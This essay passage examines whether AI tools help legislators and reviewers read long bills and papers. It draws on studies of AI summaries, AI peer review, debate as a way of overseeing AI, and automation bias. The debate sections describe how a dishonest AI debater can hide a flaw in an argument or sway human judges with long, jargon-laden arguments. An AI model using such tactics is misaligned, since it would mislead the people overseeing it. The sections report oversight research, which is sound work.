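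Summaries can mislead by leaving out qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, examined nearly 5,000 AI summaries of scientific texts and found them almost five times as likely as human-written summaries to turn a limited finding into a broad one, for example by changing "the drug helped patients in this trial" to "the drug helps patients". A summary of the 2026 permitting bill could make the same kind of mistake by stating that agencies can alter permits to protect human health, leaving out "immediate", the word that worried Earthjustice.

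In a small 2024 trial by Australia's financial regulator, its staff and Meta's Llama 2 model each summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who didn't know that AI had written some of the summaries gave the human ones 81% of the available points and the AI ones 47%. Current models are far better than Llama 2. But the assessors also thought that AI summaries could create extra work, because someone would have to check them against the originals, and a better model doesn't remove that problem.

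AI may be better suited to reading responses to public consultations than to reading bills. If hundreds of people raise the same concern, officials will still hear about it when the tool misreads a few of them, whereas misreading a single exception in a bill can reverse what the bill does for the people the exception covers. In 2025 the Scottish Government used Consult, a tool built by the UK government, to sort more than 2,000 consultation responses on cosmetic procedures into themes. The UK government said the results were nearly identical to those of officials.

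Parliaments have begun to adopt AI tools. The Italian Chamber of Deputies presented several in July 2025, including one that searches legislative files and another that helps members write amendments. Other members will have to read those amendments. Adoption doesn't show that the tools help members understand bills. A parliament could test this by giving a tool to a randomly chosen half of its offices and quizzing all of them on a new bill.

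### Forty-five scientists rate human and AI criticism

The largest study of AI criticism used 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, gave three AI systems the version of each paper that the journal's referees had seen, along with its supplementary files and any code. Each system could make up to five criticisms per paper. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms by humans and AI was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human referee for each paper.

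The last column of the table shows the share of criticisms that were correct, received the highest rating for importance and had enough evidence.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average importance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
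| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the top-rated human, but its correct criticisms tended to be more important. Its higher score on the combined measure is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). The other two AI systems did not differ significantly from the top-rated human.

The combined measure is a percentage, so it doesn't reflect the much longer lists that the top-rated humans wrote. Across the study, their criticisms received 544 ratings that were good on all three counts, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2. An editor who relied on GPT-5.2 alone would have read fewer weak criticisms but also missed many good ones, partly because the model was limited to five. When Kim and colleagues let the newer GPT-5.4 raise up to 15 criticisms, it raised about twice as many as before with no loss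 of quality, according to an AI judge they had tested against the scientists' ratings. Even then, it raised only 42% of the humans' best criticisms.

About 26% of the AI systems' criticisms did not appear in any human report, and 82% of these were correct. Some came from reading the computer code behind a paper. This impressed one scientist, who admitted to not checking code regularly because it would take too long. AI can therefore increase the amount of reviewing that gets done by doing work that people skip.

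The scientists also wrote 260 comments about the AI systems' weaknesses. The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that a criticism ignored what was normal in the field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis, although the CERN laboratory normally keeps that material internal. In another 37 comments, the scientists complained that an AI system had called something missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 faulted an air pollution paper for not correcting a known bias, but the paper described the correction in eight lines and an equation. A legislator wrongly told that a bill lacked an exemption might spend an hour looking for it, or denounce the bill for omitting it.

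Every paper in the study was eventually published. The results therefore can't show whether AI would have spotted a paper that deserved rejection, which is what a reviewer with a veto most needs to know.

### When the criticism is also too long to read

AI can produce more criticism than a reviewer has time to check. Wu (2026), in *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, built a tool that normally runs ten AI reviewers on a paper, each with a different speciality and style. Each makes five to ten comments, so the author could receive 50 to 100. At ten minutes per comment, checking them all would take 8 to 17 hours. Wu estimates that a human takes about a day to review a whole computer architecture paper. The tool reduces this work by grouping similar comments and ranking them by seriousness and how many AI reviewers made them.

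In tests on 20 papers, the AI comments covered a significant share of the points human referees had raised and added others. Wu intends the tool to help authors improve drafts before submitting them. Two large conferences, STOC and ICML, offered authors similar feedback in 2026, and 92% of participants found it helpful. Of those with theoretical papers, 35% found gaps that took more than an hour to fix.

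Authors know their own work, so they can often dismiss a mistaken AI comment in seconds, while an outside reviewer may have to read several pages to discover the same mistake. Authors' satisfaction with an AI tool is therefore weak evidence that it would save a referee or legislator much time.

### Shared blind spots

Kim and colleagues also compared each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper in 21.0% of pairs from two AI systems and 3.1% of pairs from two human referees.

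Some of this gap comes from the length of the reviews. The typical AI review had four points and the typical human review had seven. If two reviews agree on two points, that makes 2 matches in 16 pairs for the AI reviews but 2 in 49 for the human ones, which would explain a threefold gap. The actual gap was nearly sevenfold, and the scientists often complained in their comments that the AI reviews repeated one another.

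A panel of AI reviewers therefore finds fewer problems than its size suggests. Each AI system raised, on average, 36% of the humans' best criticisms. Three independent reviewers with the same success rate would together have raised about 74% (1 − 0.64³), but the three AI systems raised 59%, about what two independent reviewers would have raised. Some criticisms are harder to think of than others, so three people would probably have fallen short of 74% too.

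These systems came from three different companies, and reviewers who all used the same one would have even less variety. If each of five independent readers has a 70% chance of catching a harmful clause, they will all miss it about one time in 400 (0.3⁵). If all five rely on a single AI system with the same 70% chance, they will all miss it 30% of the time. A hundred more offices using that system would barely reduce the risk. A legislator who heard the same reassurance from all of them might also mistake it for agreement among independent experts.

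People also share blind spots, especially if they trained in the same subject. But human and AI reviewers made the same point in only about 5% of pairs, so replacing one human referee with an AI system would keep most of a panel's variety. Replacing every human referee would lose more, because the three AI systems together commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that humans had criticised but made only 46% of the humans' criticisms.

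### Judging which proposal is better

A reviewer can have a good list of a proposal's faults and still not know whether they justify rejecting it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this judgement on AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who felt confident about both had scored one at least two points higher on a five-point scale.

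The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would do so 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 did only slightly better than chance, and no other model was clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

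The human figure measures agreement, because nobody knows which proposals would have produced the better research. It applies only to pairs that a confident researcher thought were clearly different. Agreement was 53% before Baig and colleagues filtered the scores and had researchers discuss them. Other expert verdicts are similarly unreliable. Kim and colleagues note that when the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, in 2014 and again in 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

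Baig and colleagues chose this task because progress on many AI safety questions has no clear measure, unlike progress in much of mathematics and software engineering. A vote on a bill usually has no clear measure either, because legislators disagree about what would count as a good result.

A 60% success rate can be too low to change a reviewer's decision. In the earlier example, 10% of proposals are flawed and a reviewer should refuse once the chance of a flaw exceeds one in six. If an adviser who is right 60% of the time warns against a proposal, the chance of a flaw rises from 10% to about 14%, so the reviewer should still approve. A warning from an adviser who is right 77% of the time raises it to about 27%, so the reviewer should refuse. *TASTE* didn't ask models to detect flawed proposals, so these numbers are only an illustration.

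A specific criticism can be useful even if it comes from an unreliable adviser, because the reviewer can check it. For example, a reviewer who is told that section 222 gives two committee chairmen access to tax returns can open the bill and see whether it does, which isn't possible with a recommendation to refuse that gives no reasons.

### Two AI systems before a human judge

Debate is a method for turning a large judgement into a small question that a person can check. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human decides which has won. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed it in 2018 to supervise AI on tasks too big for people to check directly.

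*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One AI system writes the code, and a second claims that a certain function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The first defends the function step by step. The second disputes one step, which uses code from an outside library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the project runs a different version. The human then only has to look up the version number. For a change like Reymont's 13,000 lines of OCaml, that could replace a week of reading with a few minutes' work, as long as the second system had challenged the right function.

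There is some evidence that debate helps people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared it with group discussion and with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser. Debate helped human judges correct their mistakes, but not weaker AI judges. An institution that replaced its human judges with a cheap AI model to save time might therefore lose the benefit. When people deliberated with two AI systems, the study limited replies to 50 words, so the arguments were far simpler than those over a long bill.

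Human judges can also be swayed by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue over who was guilty in detective stories, and 369 people each judged one debate without having read the story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgement. They made the arguments longer, added jargon, included bad logic, or used early information to influence how judges saw what came later. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

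The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 2.9 to 14.2. Longer arguments had the largest estimated effect, at about 11 points, but the sample was too small to establish an effect for any one technique. The longer versions also added a supporting reason, not just length.

This may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. But participants had to spend a minimum time on each speech, and the researchers excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute, whereas legislators short of time might skip the rebuttals altogether. The judges in this experiment also had to weigh a whole case, which leaves more room for rhetoric than checking a version number does.

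### Flaws that neither side can locate

Debate has a more basic problem with long arguments. A quick test can show that a 600-digit number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that the number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ten ranges and claiming that each range contains none. At least one of those ten claims must be false, but there is no publicly known, practical way to factor such a number, so neither the honest opponent nor the dishonest debater can tell which. Whichever range the opponent picks, the dishonest debater can divide it into ten smaller ranges and repeat the claim.

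In the obfuscated-arguments problem, both sides of a debate can know that an argument contains a flaw while neither can find it, so the human judge hears an orderly case from one side and a vague objection from the other. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it had come up in experiments. A proof checker avoids it by examining every step, but most arguments about policy can't be written as formal proofs.

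Similarly, a ministry might justify a railway with a forecast built from 300 small estimates. An auditor who knows that similar railways lost money may be confident that the total is too optimistic but unable to say which estimates are wrong. If the rules require the auditor to identify a particular error, the auditor can't reject the forecast.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate that doesn't require the honest side to find the flaw. A prover breaks its claim into a few smaller claims, and an estimator states how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose estimate it thinks is too high or too low, and says which. They repeat this on that claim until they reach a question simple enough for a human to answer. The prover gains points for correctly identifying errors in the estimates, and the estimator loses the same number.

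In a simple version of the prime number example, one of the ten ranges contains a factor and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each range a 90% chance of containing none. The prover will probably pick a range that has none, so the estimator's figure will be only 10 percentage points too low. After another round of the same procedure, the error is about one point. The prover has gained very little by hiding the flaw, even though the estimator never had to find it.

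### What the prover-estimator result proves

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about this game. They measure an argument's fragility with a number, ρ. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. After *d* levels of smaller claims:

- An honest prover who can answer every smaller claim, and whose argument has fragility ρ, earns on average at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever the estimator does.
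- Against any prover, some estimator can hold the average reward to at most *P*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η. Here *P* is how often the prover's original answer is right, and η is a small error that the estimator can reduce with more computing.

With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, an honest prover earns at least 1/256. A prover who is right only half the time can be limited to 1/512 plus η. Training an AI system to maximise its reward should therefore teach it to give correct answers, if η is small enough and the training finds the best strategy.

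The honest estimator needs only moderately more computing than its opponent, as long as each step involves few claims. The theorem's bound on the estimator's computing grows roughly eightfold with each claim added to a step.

The argument also has to be stable, meaning that ρ is small. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives ρ = 4. An argument in which all ten steps must hold is less stable, with ρ = 10. If each step fails 10% of the time and no two fail together, the conclusion always fails.

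An honest prover may lose with a correct argument if the argument is too fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their method can't distinguish such an argument from a false one with a hidden flaw. In effect, the method refuses by default, which suits a reviewer who can turn down some sound proposals, but not Congress on the night before a shutdown.

They expect stability to be common in law and science, where conclusions often rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. That may be true of a question such as whether a company caused an accident, but it is less likely to be true of a bill's effect, which can depend on a single word such as "immediate".

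The theorem also assumes that the human answers the last small question correctly, and it doesn't show that existing AI systems would learn to play the game well. The way an earlier version of the paper defined stability caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the paper's current authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

### Who sets up the system and who checks it

The argument that AI will make vetoes a formality rests on the premise that reviewers depend on summaries from the proposer's side. AI-assisted reading changes this only if the reviewer controls the AI system. In September 2025, House Speaker Mike Johnson announced that House staff would get Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A member who uses Copilot to study an omnibus bill no longer depends only on the leaders' talking points, but still depends on a system that the House chose for everyone.

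An AI system's instructions can matter as much as the choice of system. In *TASTE*, swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' estimates of which was better by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs they tested. Whoever writes the instructions for a shared reading tool could therefore influence many reviewers, perhaps without meaning to. Proposers can influence the results too. Wang and colleagues cite controlled studies in which authors could improve AI assessments of a paper without improving its evidence.

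Reviewers may also stop checking what the system tells them. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

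The radiologists had the whole image in front of them. A legislator checking a summary of a 1,500-page bill has to find the relevant pages, and often an older statute as well, so is probably more tempted to accept the summary. Requiring a page reference for every claim would help legislators catch mistakes in the summary, but wouldn't show them what it had left out.

### Whether cheaper reading makes proposals longer

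Faster reading may encourage proposers to write more. At 200 words a page, a 1,000-page bill takes about 14 hours to read. If an AI system flags 12 passages and each takes 20 minutes to check, the legislator needs four hours. But if the number of flagged passages grows with the length of the bill, checking a 3,500-page bill with the system takes 14 hours, as long as reading the 1,000-page bill without it. Leaders could also use the tool as an excuse to tell members that they no longer need three days with a text.

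AI-assisted reading could also make proposals shorter. In Perez-Richet and Prady's model, if an AI system improved a lenient reviewer's understanding enough, good proposers would no longer have a motive to add complexity. This wouldn't shorten a bill that is long because many members each wanted something in it.

It will be hard to tell which effect is larger, because legislatures are getting AI drafting and reading tools at about the same time. If bills get longer after a parliament adopts both, either could be the cause. A better comparison would be to give some committees within one parliament the reading tool a year before the others and measure the bills each committee receives.
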